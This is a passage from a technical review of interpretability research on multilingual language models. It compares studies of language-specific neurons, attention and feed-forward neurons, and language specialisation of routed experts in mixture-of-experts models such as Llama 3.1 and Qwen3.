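*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports a U-shaped profile for the same Llama 3.1 8B, both with LAPE and with its own overlap measure. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups whose activation curves overlap as little as possible. It keeps the 1% of neurons with the clearest split and assigns each to the smaller group. If that group is only Japanese, the neuron counts as specific to Japanese. The table gives the single-language neurons from this overlap method alongside the LAPE neurons, for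 Llama 3.1 and for SmolLM3 3B, a smaller model with 36 layers:

| Model and method | First six layers | Next six | Last six | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LAPE | 199 | 131 | 2,642 | 4,587 |
| Llama 3.1, overlap | 143 | 35 | 2,165 | 2,972 |
| SmolLM3, LAPE | 500 | 64 | 1,905 | 3,962 |
| SmolLM3, overlap | 288 | 10 | 1,486 | 2,254 |

Each row has a U shape, but the early side is low. In Llama 3.1, the first six layers make up 19% of the network but hold less than 5% of the neurons selected by either method. Nearly half of the 199 LAPE neurons in these layers are in layer 3. The LAPE counts also rise slightly around layers 8 to 10 and are highest in layers 27 and 28, as Gurgurov and colleagues found. The two studies agree closely on the LAPE profile of Llama 3.1 and differ mainly in whether they describe it as U-shaped.

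SmolLM3 has a clearer early peak, with about 13% of its language-specific neurons in the first six layers under both methods. This is still less than the 17% that an even spread would give.

### Model, training and script

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, made the most useful comparison between old and new models. They used the same six languages, the same selection rule (the lowest 1% by LAPE) and Wikipedia text for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Language-specific neurons lay mainly in the upper layers of all four models, but Llama 2 also had a second peak near the input that Llama 3.1 lacked. This difference must come from the models, because the method was the same.

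Namazifard and Galke call Llama 2 monolingual and suggest that multilingual models organise information more hierarchically. That explanation doesn't fit the earlier results for XGLM and BLOOM, which are multilingual and mostly have peaks at both ends of the network. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, only about 5% of Llama 3.1's training data is not in English, so it isn't strongly multilingual.

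*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found language-selective neurons mainly in the final layers of instruction-tuned models. It suggests that instruction tuning merges early language-specific processing into a form shared across languages. But the Llama 3.1 model that Gurgurov and colleagues tested had few language-selective neurons in its early layers even without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may reduce the early peak further, but it can't be the only reason the peak is small.

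Another candidate is the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens before the first layer. Llama 3.1's vocabulary is about four times as large as Llama 2's, so it can represent more whole words or characters as single tokens. If Llama 2 receives Chinese text in smaller fragments, its early layers may need extra neurons to assemble them. None of these studies varied only the tokeniser, so this remains a guess.

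Script seems to affect how many neurons are specific to a language. In Llama 3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found 681 neurons for Chinese, 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan, considerably more than for languages in the Latin alphabet. The Chinese and Tibetan neurons were also the most concentrated in deep layers. But in Llama 2 7B, the Chinese neurons lay earliest of the six languages tested, so an unfamiliar script doesn't lead to early neurons in every model.

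A neuron can also be specific to a language that the model hardly knows. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a Persian model that reads text in both directions. The selected neurons lay mostly in layer 2 and the top layers, and most were specific to Japanese. English, French, German and Turkish had few or none. The paper interprets this as a capacity to process Japanese tokens. A Persian model is unlikely to have learned much Japanese, so these neurons may instead respond to unfamiliar characters.

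### How the selection rule affects the profile

The studies also differ in how many neurons they keep and how those neurons are divided among languages. Kojima and colleagues kept the same number for every language, while LAPE ranks all neurons together, so some languages have many more than others. In Llama 2 70B, Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English and about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other six languages. A combined LAPE profile therefore gives little information about English. The overlap method also produces uneven counts, with Indonesian and French accounting for 57% of its single-language neurons in Llama 3.1.

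A neuron's LAPE also depends on which languages a study compares. Suppose a neuron is equally active in German, Dutch, Danish and Swedish, and silent in all other languages. In a study that includes only German from this group, its LAPE is zero, the lowest possible score. In a study that includes all four, its LAPE is log 4, or 1.39. The choice of languages doesn't seem to change the overall profile of Llama 3.1 much, since LAPE gave similar results with seven languages and with 21.

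### Similar profiles from different neurons

Two methods can agree on how many neurons a layer has without selecting the same ones. In layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selects 43 neurons and the overlap method selects 22, but only one neuron is in both sets. Layer 3 is a better example because the counts are almost equal:

| Llama 3.1 8B | LAPE | Overlap method | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 43 | 22 | 1 |
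| Layer 3 | 90 | 91 | 34 |
| Layer 28 | 691 | 504 | 176 |
| All 32 layers | 4,587 | 2,972 | 989 |

The published counts for the 32 layers add up to these totals. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 30 neurons, far fewer than the 989 shared here. Even so, only 15% of the neurons that either method selects are in both sets, so a matching profile is weak evidence that two studies have found the same neurons.

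The authors then replaced each neuron's value with its average over the other languages and measured the rise in prediction error on Wikipedia text, averaged over seven languages:

| Neurons selected by | Number | Rise on own language | Rise on other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Overlap method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |

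The LAPE-only group is the largest, but it has the smallest effect on its own language and the largest effect on others. Many of its neurons are probably less important or less specific than their low entropy suggests. The group makes up 78% of the LAPE selection, so a LAPE profile mostly shows where this group's neurons lie.

The methods differ most on English. LAPE selects 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1, and replacing their values raises the error on English by only 0.004. The overlap method selects 188 neurons, and replacing their values raises the error by 1.466. Most of these 188 neurons have a negative average value on English text, so LAPE misses them.

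The effect also depends on how one switches the neurons off. Setting the same 188 neurons to zero raises the error by only 0.011, because their normal values on English are already close to zero, so an experimenter who tried only zero would conclude that the neurons don't matter.

### Neurons for one language and for several

The overlap method also finds neurons whose smaller group contains two or three languages. These are less specific than single-language neurons, so comparing the two gives some idea of how depth varies with specificity. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* describes the multi-language neurons as rare in the first layers and increasingly common in deeper ones. In Llama 3.1, layers 0 to 2 have four multi-language neurons and 38 single-language ones, while the last layer has 166 multi-language neurons.

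Single-language neurons also become much more common with depth, however, so the counts alone can't show whether the balance between the two kinds changes. Dividing the 32 layers into quarters gives a different picture:

| Layers of Llama 3.1 8B | One language | Several languages | Share for several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 153 | 31 | 17% |
| 8–15 | 66 | 52 | 44% |
| 16–23 | 361 | 114 | 24% |
| 24–31 | 2,392 | 457 | 16% |

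The share is highest in the second quarter of the layers, where both kinds are rare. In SmolLM3, it is 5% in the first quarter, 38% in the second, 37% in the third and 17% in the last. This pattern fits the idea that the middle layers represent text in a less language-dependent way. BLOOM's languages also shared most of their concept experts in the middle layers. The pattern doesn't support a simple rule that less specific neurons lie deeper. The last layer of Llama 3.1 is an exception, with a share of 43%.

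Of the 403 Chinese neurons in Llama 3.1, 376 also belong to at least one other language, most often Japanese. Replacing the values of the 27 purely Chinese neurons raises the error on Chinese by only 0.009. Doing the same to the 232 neurons shared only by Chinese and Japanese raises the error by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Tang and colleagues had also found that the two languages share about 25% of their neurons in Llama 2, and suggested that this is because they share characters.

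Kojima and colleagues report much less sharing. In XGLM-564M, they found that every pair of languages had under 5% of neurons in common. Their appendix gives a higher figure for BLOOM-560M, where French and Spanish share 168 of 2,000 neurons (8.4%).

### Culture neurons

Namazifard and Galke also looked for culture-specific neurons. They collected text on proverbs, values, social norms and other topics for six cultures, and computed the same kind of entropy over cultures instead of languages. The culture neurons, like the language neurons, lay mainly in the upper layers.

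A culture neuron is "pure" if it is not also specific to that culture's language. On average, 56.7% of culture neurons were pure. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing only the pure neurons had 76.3% of the effect of zeroing all culture neurons, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

This separation is less clear than the term suggests, because the culture texts also differ in language. One German survey item, for example, became the sentence "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important in my life"). A neuron that mainly detects German could have low enough entropy to pass the 1% cut-off on the culture texts but narrowly miss it on Wikipedia, and so count as purely cultural. Culture and language neurons may therefore lie at similar depths partly because some of the culture neurons are detecting language. Presenting every culture's material in English would help test this.

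### Changing the language of the output

Tang and colleagues set the neurons for each language to zero in Llama 2 70B and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Removing one language's neurons could also affect another language. Removing the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, nearly as much as removing the Spanish neurons, which lowered it to 2.01.

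Replacing the values of the overlap method's neurons did more selective damage. In Llama 3.1, it lowered accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, by an average of 4.94 percentage points in the affected language and left accuracy in the others almost unchanged. The model's normal accuracy was 47% and guessing would give 25%, so the loss is about a fifth of the model's margin over guessing.

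Forcing neurons can also make a model write in a chosen language. Kojima and colleagues fixed the top and bottom 1,000 neurons for a language at their median values and let the models write without a prompt. The average share of text in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M, but only from 15% to 36% in Llama 2 7B. Forcing worked better in Llama 2 when the prompt asked it to translate an English sentence without naming the target language. Forcing its German neurons then raised the share of German output from 0% to 66%. When the prompt did name a language, forcing the neurons for another language usually had little effect.

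Gurgurov and colleagues added the average values for the target language to the neurons' existing values instead of replacing them, and set the neurons for the input language to zero. They asked Llama 3.1 six simple questions in each of 21 languages and tried to make it answer in another. With the 5% of neurons lowest in LAPE, this worked in 55% of cases, compared with 43% when they replaced the values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself.

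The overlap method's English neurons fall into two groups, according to whether their average value on English is positive or negative. Which group works better depends on the direction of the switch. Using the positive group switched Llama 3.1 from other languages into English in 96% of cases, compared with 71% for the negative group. For switches from English into another language, the positive group worked in only 15% of cases and the negative group in 75%.

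These experiments changed early and late neurons together, so they show that the selected neurons influence the output but not how much each group contributes. In Llama 3.1, the late neurons probably account for most of the effect because there are many more of them. Each early neuron could still have a larger effect than each late one, because its effect passes through all the later layers.

It is less clear whether such control improves a model's performance. Gurgurov and colleagues report that activating the target language's neurons raised translation scores by up to 10%. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) concluded that these neurons do not help with the related aim of carrying a skill over from one language to another.

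## Feed-forward and attention neurons compared

Studies of GPT-2 and Pythia found more expert units in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. GPT-2 Large has 3.5 times as many in its feed-forward layers, and only a modest part of this difference arises because those layers have more neurons. Feed-forward neurons may also correspond more closely to concepts than attention neurons do. Attention could represent the same concepts in whole heads, which a count of single neurons would miss. If so, the higher feed-forward count would be weak evidence of where a model processes concepts.

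Some methods can't compare feed-forward and attention neurons because they score only one kind. In 2022, Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for "knowledge neurons", which help the model BERT fill in a missing fact (described in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, 2024). They scored only feed-forward neurons, so every knowledge neuron is in a feed-forward layer by definition.

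The same is true of the concept neurons that *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) found in GPT-2 Large. The study averaged the model's final-layer vectors over 2,000 sentences about a concept and fed the average back in as if it were a token embedding. It then set each feed-forward neuron to zero in turn and measured how much the probabilities of related words changed. Switching off the top 11 "male" neurons lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the gender of men in short biographies from 98% to 5%, while accuracy for women rose from 95% to 99%. This shows that a few feed-forward neurons can have a large effect, but attention neurons might too. The study doesn't break down its results by layer either.

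### Neurons with and without a preferred basis

A layer has a preferred basis if its design singles out particular coordinates, so that replacing them with mixtures of each other would change what the network computes. The values in an attention head have no preferred basis, because the output projection can compensate for any rotation of them. In GPT-2, each head has 64 value neurons, and a rotation replaces each with a mixture of the originals. Rotations can therefore turn a trained model into endless versions that produce the same text but have different value neurons, and perhaps different numbers of expert units.

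In the feed-forward layer, rotating a vector and later rotating it back can change the result, because the layer applies a non-linear function in between. Suppose the function sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the coordinates matter. The coordinates of both widened vectors in a gated layer also matter, because the layer multiplies the vectors entry by entry.

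GPT-2's queries and keys have no preferred basis either, since one can rotate them together. The outputs of the two projections are coordinates of the residual stream, which one can also rotate by adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The only exception is the direction that GPT-2's normalisation removes when it subtracts the mean.

Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary position encoding, which limits how queries and keys can be rotated without changing their dot products. It divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. A further rotation that mixed two pairs would change the dot products because the pairs turn at different speeds, so only rotations within a pair leave them unchanged. In a head with 128 coordinates, such a rotation can spread a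 query neuron's signal over at most two neurons, while a rotation of the values can still spread a value neuron's signal over all 128.

The argument shows that a network doesn't need particular attention coordinates, but training may still favour some, because common optimisers adjust the step size for each weight separately. Even an arbitrary coordinate can be selective, as the many expert units in Pythia's first attention layer suggest.

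### Total influence and strong single neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, scored both kinds of neuron in GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B, on questions whose answer is a language, capital, country, colour, number or month. They counted each value coordinate of a head as one attention neuron. A neuron's score is the rise in the log probability of the correct answer when its contribution is added to the residual stream and the output matrix is applied at once. These are the summed scores for Llama-7B:

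| Neurons | Language | Capital | Country | Colour | Number | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 6.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| All feed-forward | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Top 100 attention | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Top 100 feed-forward | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Attention contributes more in total for four of the six kinds of answer, but the strongest feed-forward neurons always score higher than the strongest attention neurons. Many feed-forward neurons also have negative scores, which cancel most of the positive ones. For languages, feed-forward layers would therefore seem more important if judged by their number of strong neurons, although attention seems more important by total contribution.

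Comparing the top 100 neurons of each type also favours the type with more neurons. Llama-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons and 131,072 attention neurons by this definition, so the top 100 attention neurons are the same fraction of their type as the top 269 feed-forward neurons. For languages, the top 200 feed-forward neurons have a total score of 8.2, and the next 69 can't score higher on average than those ranked 101 to 200. The top 269 therefore average at most about 0.035 each, the same as the top 100 attention neurons. For numbers, the same adjustment reduces the feed-forward lead from 3.3-fold to at most 1.8-fold.

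This correction assumes that each attention neuron has one score. Yu and Ananiadou's formula for the total number of contributions counts each attention neuron once per token position. If they ranked each position's contribution separately, attention contributions would outnumber feed-forward ones for any prompt of three or more tokens.

Some attention neurons look meaningful. One in layer 23 of Llama-7B promotes words such as "German", "Greek" and "Dutch". This doesn't necessarily contradict the rotation argument, because in a head that mostly handles countries and languages, almost any mixture of the values might promote such words. Llama-7B does seem to have specialised heads. Setting the top 1% of heads for one kind of knowledge to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 48% for that kind of knowledge and by 9% for unrelated knowledge. This result doesn't depend on the choice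 of coordinates, because a rotation inside a head leaves its output unchanged.

The score also affects how deep the important neurons appear to be, because it measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. The ten most important layers for each kind of answer were all in the second half of both models. Yu and Ananiadou then looked for neurons that activate the ones in these late layers, and found many in shallow and middle feed-forward layers. Setting 1,000 of the shallow neurons to zero for each question lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 95% in both models, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by about 1%.

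### Seven models on legal and other tasks

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, used a simplified attribution score, which also includes indirect effects. They multiplied each neuron's value by the gradient at that value instead of the gradient averaged over many steps, so they could score every neuron with one backward pass. They averaged the scores over training examples, selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each task and set them to zero on test questions.

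The tasks were three sets of multiple-choice law questions (Chinese, American and Swiss), school mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 0.5% is 5,570 neurons, which matches a total that counts both widened feed-forward vectors and the queries, keys and values. Feed-forward neurons make up 82% of that total, queries 12%, and keys and values 3% each.

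| Model | Where the top 0.5% mainly lie | Share common to all seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Middle feed-forward layers | 14% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Middle feed-forward layers | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B and 14B | Feed-forward, queries and keys, at all depths | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Queries and keys, first two-thirds of the layers | 37% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Queries and keys, first two-thirds of the layers | 20% |
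| GPT-OSS-20B | Queries and keys, from shallow to deep | 0% |

The pattern differed between models but was broadly the same for all tasks within a model. The Llama result is the clearest evidence that expert units are not always mostly feed-forward neurons, since queries and keys make up only 15% of the neurons scored.

The GPT-OSS result is harder to interpret because GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model. Its top 0.5% is 1,305 neurons, which implies a total of about 261,000. Queries, keys and values account for 122,880 of these, leaving about 5,760 feed-forward neurons per layer. One routed expert has that many, but each layer has 32 experts, and Onami and colleagues don't explain how they treated the rest. Scoring every expert's neurons separately would have raised the feed-forward share of the total from 53% to 97%. The attention majority in this model may therefore result from how the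 neurons were counted.

In both Qwen3 models, the influential neurons included keys but not values. There are as many keys as values, so the number of neurons can't explain this, but the rotation argument can. Suppose a value neuron has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.2, while its neighbour has an activation and gradient of zero. They score 0.2 and 0. After a 45-degree rotation, both have an activation of 0.71 and a gradient of 0.14, so each scores 0.1. The sum is still 0.2, but with a cut-off of 0.15 the number of influential neurons falls from one to zero. Value coordinates can mix freely throughout a head, so the head's influence could be spread over many value neurons that all miss the cut-off. Another possibility is that keys matter more on these tasks, for example when the model has to choose between listed options. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

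The selected neurons are also probably not all involved in legal or medical reasoning. The common-sense test, PIQA, has two options per question, so guessing gives 50%. Llama fell from 83% to 0% when its selected neurons were set to zero, which suggests that it stopped giving valid answers. Gemma 4 scored below 1% on PIQA even without intervention. Some of the neurons may therefore be needed for following the answer format.

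This would help explain what happened when the team excluded the neurons common to all seven tasks. In Llama, the remaining neurons for medicine, PIQA and two of the law tests tended to lie in the middle feed-forward layers, and in Qwen3 they were spread over all feed-forward layers. Setting these remaining neurons to zero mostly harmed only the task they came from. GPT-OSS had no common neurons to exclude, and its influential neurons were still in queries and keys.

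Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, dealt with the format problem in advance. They scored neurons the same way on questions about everyday life in 16 countries, then subtracted each neuron's score on prompts containing only the answer options and instructions. They also removed neurons that scored highly on reading questions whose answer was a country name. Setting the remaining "culture-general" neurons to zero lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 60% to 32%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. These neurons lay mostly in shallow to middle feed-forward layers in all six models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-14B.

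However, the feed-forward majority is partly a result of how the team selected neurons. They kept the top 1% of feed-forward neurons but only 0.2% of attention neurons, because masking more attention neurons in Gemma 3 12B did little specific harm to cultural knowledge. In Llama 3.1, these cut-offs alone make about 92% of the candidates feed-forward neurons, compared with 70% for equal cut-offs. For neurons specific to one culture, the team used a 0.3% cut-off for both components and still found mostly feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 12B. This is better evidence, but it comes from a model in which Onami and colleagues also found feed-forward neurons in the middle layers. Even in that model, the highest-scoring culture-general neuron was an attention query neuron in layer 15.

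Onami and colleagues explain the disagreement differently, suggesting that middle feed-forward layers matter most for short questions about general knowledge and less for long, complex inputs. Their own results count against this, since Gemma's neurons lay in the middle feed-forward layers on all seven tasks, including the legal ones. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who disrupted the name of a fact's subject and then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time. Restoring middle feed-forward layers had the largest effect at the subject's last token. The experiment compared whole layers, so the result can't be due to the number of neurons or the choice of coordinates, but it applies only to recalling facts.

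### Ranking whole attention heads

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, avoid the problem of coordinates by scoring heads instead of neurons. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery, first represents a concept as a vector v. This can be the model's average internal vector over prompts that involve the concept, or the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature. For each head h, they then compute

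score(h) = average over prompts of cos(aₕ, v)

where aₕ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The three to ten heads with the highest scores form the concept's "module".

The five attention heads selected for "French" in Gemma 2 2B, out of 208, were all in the second half of the network. When the team multiplied these heads' outputs by −1 and asked the model 3,188 questions in French, the share of answers in French fell from 85% to 2%. The heads' late position is consistent with newer models having many language-specific neurons in their late layers. In an image classifier, the three heads for "tabby cat" were in the last layers. Across all labels, reversing a label's heads reduced accuracy on that label to about zero and had a much smaller effect on the others.

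A module for step-by-step reasoning had a weaker effect. Amplifying five heads raised the score on a school mathematics test from 84.6% to 85.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 54.4% to 56.7% in Gemma 7B. The team chose how much to amplify the heads by searching over several values. The gain in Llama is about 11 of the 1,319 test questions, which is small enough to be chance.

These interventions show that a few heads can control the output language or an image label. They are weaker evidence about how deep such heads lie, because the method favours late heads when v comes from the end of the network. For images, v is a row of the final output matrix. An early head might write a signal that later layers convert into "tabby cat", but its output would have a low cosine with v. Cosine also ignores length, so a head that adds very little can score highly. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking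 doesn't establish causation, and they report no control with randomly chosen heads. They didn't score feed-forward layers, so their results can't show whether those layers or attention heads represent concepts better.

### What a fair comparison would require

The studies that score neurons start from very different baselines:

| Study and model | Feed-forward neurons scored | Attention neurons scored | Feed-forward share |
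|---|---|---|---|
| Suau and colleagues, GPT-2 Large | Widened and narrowed vectors | Queries, keys, values, output projection | 56% |
| Yu and Ananiadou, Llama-7B | Hidden vector | Value coordinates | 73% |
| Yamamoto and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Gate only | Queries, keys, values | 70% |
| Onami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Gate and second widened vector | Queries, keys, values | 82% |
| Kavuri and colleagues, GPT-2 Large | Hidden vector | None | 100% |

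Keys and values can be compared fairly within one study in that there are equal numbers of each, though the coordinates of values can be rotated more freely. It is also fair to compare the same component at different depths if its width is constant. None of the comparisons between feed-forward and attention neurons controls for both number and coordinates. The evidence so far supports the claim that feed-forward layers lead attention in single neurons that strongly detect concepts, at least in GPT-2, but it doesn't show that attention represents concepts less well.

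A fair test would score the same concepts on the same sentences in every component of one model, and compare equal numbers of neurons from each component. Each block of Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 keys and 1,024 values, so the experimenter would randomly draw 1,024 neurons from the block's queries and another 1,024 from its feed-forward hidden vector, and repeat the draw several times. Counting the neurons with an AP above 0.5, and then those above 0.9, would show whether the comparison depends on the threshold.

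The next step would be to rotate the values in each head at random, adjusting the output projection to compensate, and to rotate queries and keys only within their rotary pairs. The model's output would stay the same, so any change in the number of expert units would come from the coordinates alone. If the number of value experts barely changed, the original value neurons would be no more meaningful than random mixtures.

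Researchers can't rotate the feed-forward hidden vector inside the model, but they can record its values and rotate those in groups of 128 neurons, the size of an attention head. If this removed most of the feed-forward experts, their lead would depend on single neurons lining up with concepts. If the rotated feed-forward groups still had more experts than the rotated heads, the preferred basis could not fully explain the lead.

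Finally, a linear classifier trained on each head's 128 values, and on each group of 128 feed-forward neurons, would measure how well the whole group separates a concept. With a standard penalty on the size of the classifier's weights, rotating the values would not change the result. If heads did as well as feed-forward groups despite having fewer expert units, the feed-forward majority would reflect how single neurons behave rather than where the model holds the concept.

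## Where routed experts specialise by language, subject and image input

Researchers measure how routed experts specialise by comparing the share of tokens that the router sends to each expert for different languages or subjects. In recent models, experts used mainly for one language lie in layers near the input and output, while experts used more for mathematics lie in the layers between. Most of this evidence comes from one model family, Qwen3.

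### Mixtral at three depths

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialise by subject in layers 0, 15 and 31 of Mixtral 8x7B, the first, a middle and the last of its 32 layers, using parts of the Pile, a large and mostly English text collection. At all three depths, the router divided scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles among the eight experts in very similar proportions. It divided only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems slightly differently, most visibly in the first and last layers. The form of the text mattered more than its subject. In program code, for example, the router tended to send indentation to the same experts, again mainly in the first and last layers.

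Mixtral's experts have little room to specialise by subject. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would process 25% of them, which is probably more than any one subject makes up. An expert that received every philosophy token would get only four times its even share of them, compared with 16 times in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Language-exclusive experts in Qwen3

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, examined all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran 900 parallel samples from the reading test Belebele through the model in each of ten languages. For every layer and language, they took the 15 experts that received the largest shares of that language's tokens. They call an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounts for more than 0.4 of the expert's summed shares over all ten. For example, an expert that receives 30% of Bengali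 tokens and 4% of tokens in each of the other nine languages is exclusive to Bengali, because Bengali accounts for 0.30/0.66, or about 0.45, of the sum.

This definition is looser than the word "exclusive" suggests. An expert can count as exclusive to one language even when more than half of the summed shares come from other languages, and an expert used equally for Chinese and Japanese, and for no other language, counts as exclusive to both.

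In almost all ten languages, exclusive experts were relatively common in early layers, rare in the middle and common again in late layers. Language-specific neurons in some dense models follow the same U-shape. The paper plots the number per layer but doesn't tabulate it. Pairs of languages also shared the most routing in the middle layers. Among the 13 languages compared in the final layer, routing was most similar between those with a common family or script, such as Russian and Ukrainian.

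Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about which languages have the most exclusive experts. In the main text they name English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, but in the appendix they name Bengali and Swahili. In both places they report that languages such as French and German have few.

The choice of languages may explain part of this. An expert used equally for English, French and Spanish counts as shared, because each language accounts for only a third of its use. An expert used equally for Bengali, Hindi and Marathi counts as exclusive to Bengali, because the other two languages aren't in the comparison. Bengali may therefore have many "exclusive" experts because the study includes none of its close relatives.

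To test what the experts do, Chen and colleagues prevented the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts in five layers at a time. They then gave the model mathematics word problems from MGSM, a test that exists in many languages. The table shows accuracy in percent when each language loses its own experts, and how often the answer was in the right language:

| Layers masked | Swahili accuracy | Bengali accuracy | Average of six other languages | Right language, all eight |
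|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 84.8 | 89.4 | 90.9 |
| 0–4 | 6.8 | 53.6 | 87.4 | 92.0 |
| 22–26 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| 43–47 | 20.4 | 72.4 | 89.1 | 56.9 |

Masking early experts made the model misread the problems, and nearly all of the damage was to Swahili and Bengali. Masking late experts often changed the language of the answer. The model could still solve French problems, with accuracy rising slightly from 86.4% to 88.0%, but the share it answered in French fell from 88% to 4%. English was unaffected, which suggests that the model defaults to English or that shared experts can produce it.

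These results are good evidence that a few late experts control the output language. French has few exclusive experts, yet losing those in the last five layers made the model stop writing French. The early experts are less clearly tied to one language. Masking Bengali's early experts also lowered Swahili accuracy from 54.8% to 34.4%, and masking Swahili's lowered Bengali accuracy from 84.8% to 72.8%.

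The weak effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because exclusive experts are scarce there, so the mask removed fewer of them than at either end. Masking the same number of experts in every window, for example the ten that each language uses most, would show whether middle-layer experts matter less or the mask removed too few.

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve the model's answers by steering the router. In layers 10 to 39, they raised the scores of shared experts used for English or Chinese, in proportion to each expert's association with that language. With English as the source, average accuracy in six other languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7% on the easiest part of PolyMath, another multilingual mathematics test. With Chinese, it rose to 81.5%. Swahili gained 7.2 points from English steering, almost two thirds of the six languages' combined gain, while Japanese and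 German gained nothing. Steering early or late layers lowered the average by about one point.

The scores move in steps of 0.8 points, or one problem in 125, so gains of 0.8 or 1.6 points mean one or two more correct answers. The team also reports results for the steering strength that worked best. The benefit for Swahili is plausible, but the smaller gains could be due to chance.

### What an average over layers hides

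Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) compared Hebrew and English in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, and their results give a very different impression of how common language specialists are. They studied the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, before instruction tuning, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. Nemotron's 52 layers consist of 23 MoE layers, 6 attention layers and 23 Mamba-2 layers, which carry information along the text by a different mechanism from attention. Both models have 128 routed experts in each MoE layer.

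The team used about 1,300 parallel passages, mainly from TED talks. For each expert, they took the router's average probability on Hebrew and on English text and computed

index = (Hebrew − English) / (Hebrew + English)

An index above 0.1 makes an expert Hebrew-specific, and one below −0.1 makes it English-specific. The Hebrew probability therefore needs to be only 22% higher than the English one, since 0.55/0.45 is 1.22. The team averaged the index over all MoE layers and also repeated the measurement after further training on a mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English:

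| Model | Hebrew-specific | English-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, further training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, original | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, further training | 0 | 1 | 127 |

In the original Qwen3, 72 of 128 expert positions (56.2%) have a language preference by this rule, compared with 34 of 128 (26.6%) in Nemotron. Each position is a number in the list of experts, and its score is averaged over every MoE layer. The models have far more routed experts than positions: 48 × 128 = 6,144 in Qwen3 and 2,944 in Nemotron. Expert 5 in layer 3 and expert 5 in layer 30 are unrelated networks, so their average doesn't describe any expert. If the first has an index of +0.5 and the second −0.5, the average is zero and position 5 counts as shared, although both experts have a strong preference.

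Averaging over 48 unrelated networks should make large values rare. Even if every expert in Qwen3 served only one language, chosen by coin toss, a plain average would put 47% of the positions beyond 0.1 in either direction. The reported figure is 56%, although real experts are much less exclusive. This may be because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged the router probabilities before computing the index, which would give heavily used experts more weight. Regardless, 56.2% is not the share of Qwen3's experts that prefer a language, and it can't be compared with the number of exclusive experts in a layer.

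Their layer-by-layer measures are more informative. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical proportions, to compare how Hebrew and English text was distributed over the experts. The average was 0.72 in Qwen3 and 0.82 in Nemotron, and the deepest layers had the lowest values in both models. Similarity was also lower in Qwen3's early layers, which gives the same U-shape that Chen and colleagues found in that model. Bar Joseph and colleagues report no such early dip for Nemotron, so only the late divergence appears in both of these quite different designs.

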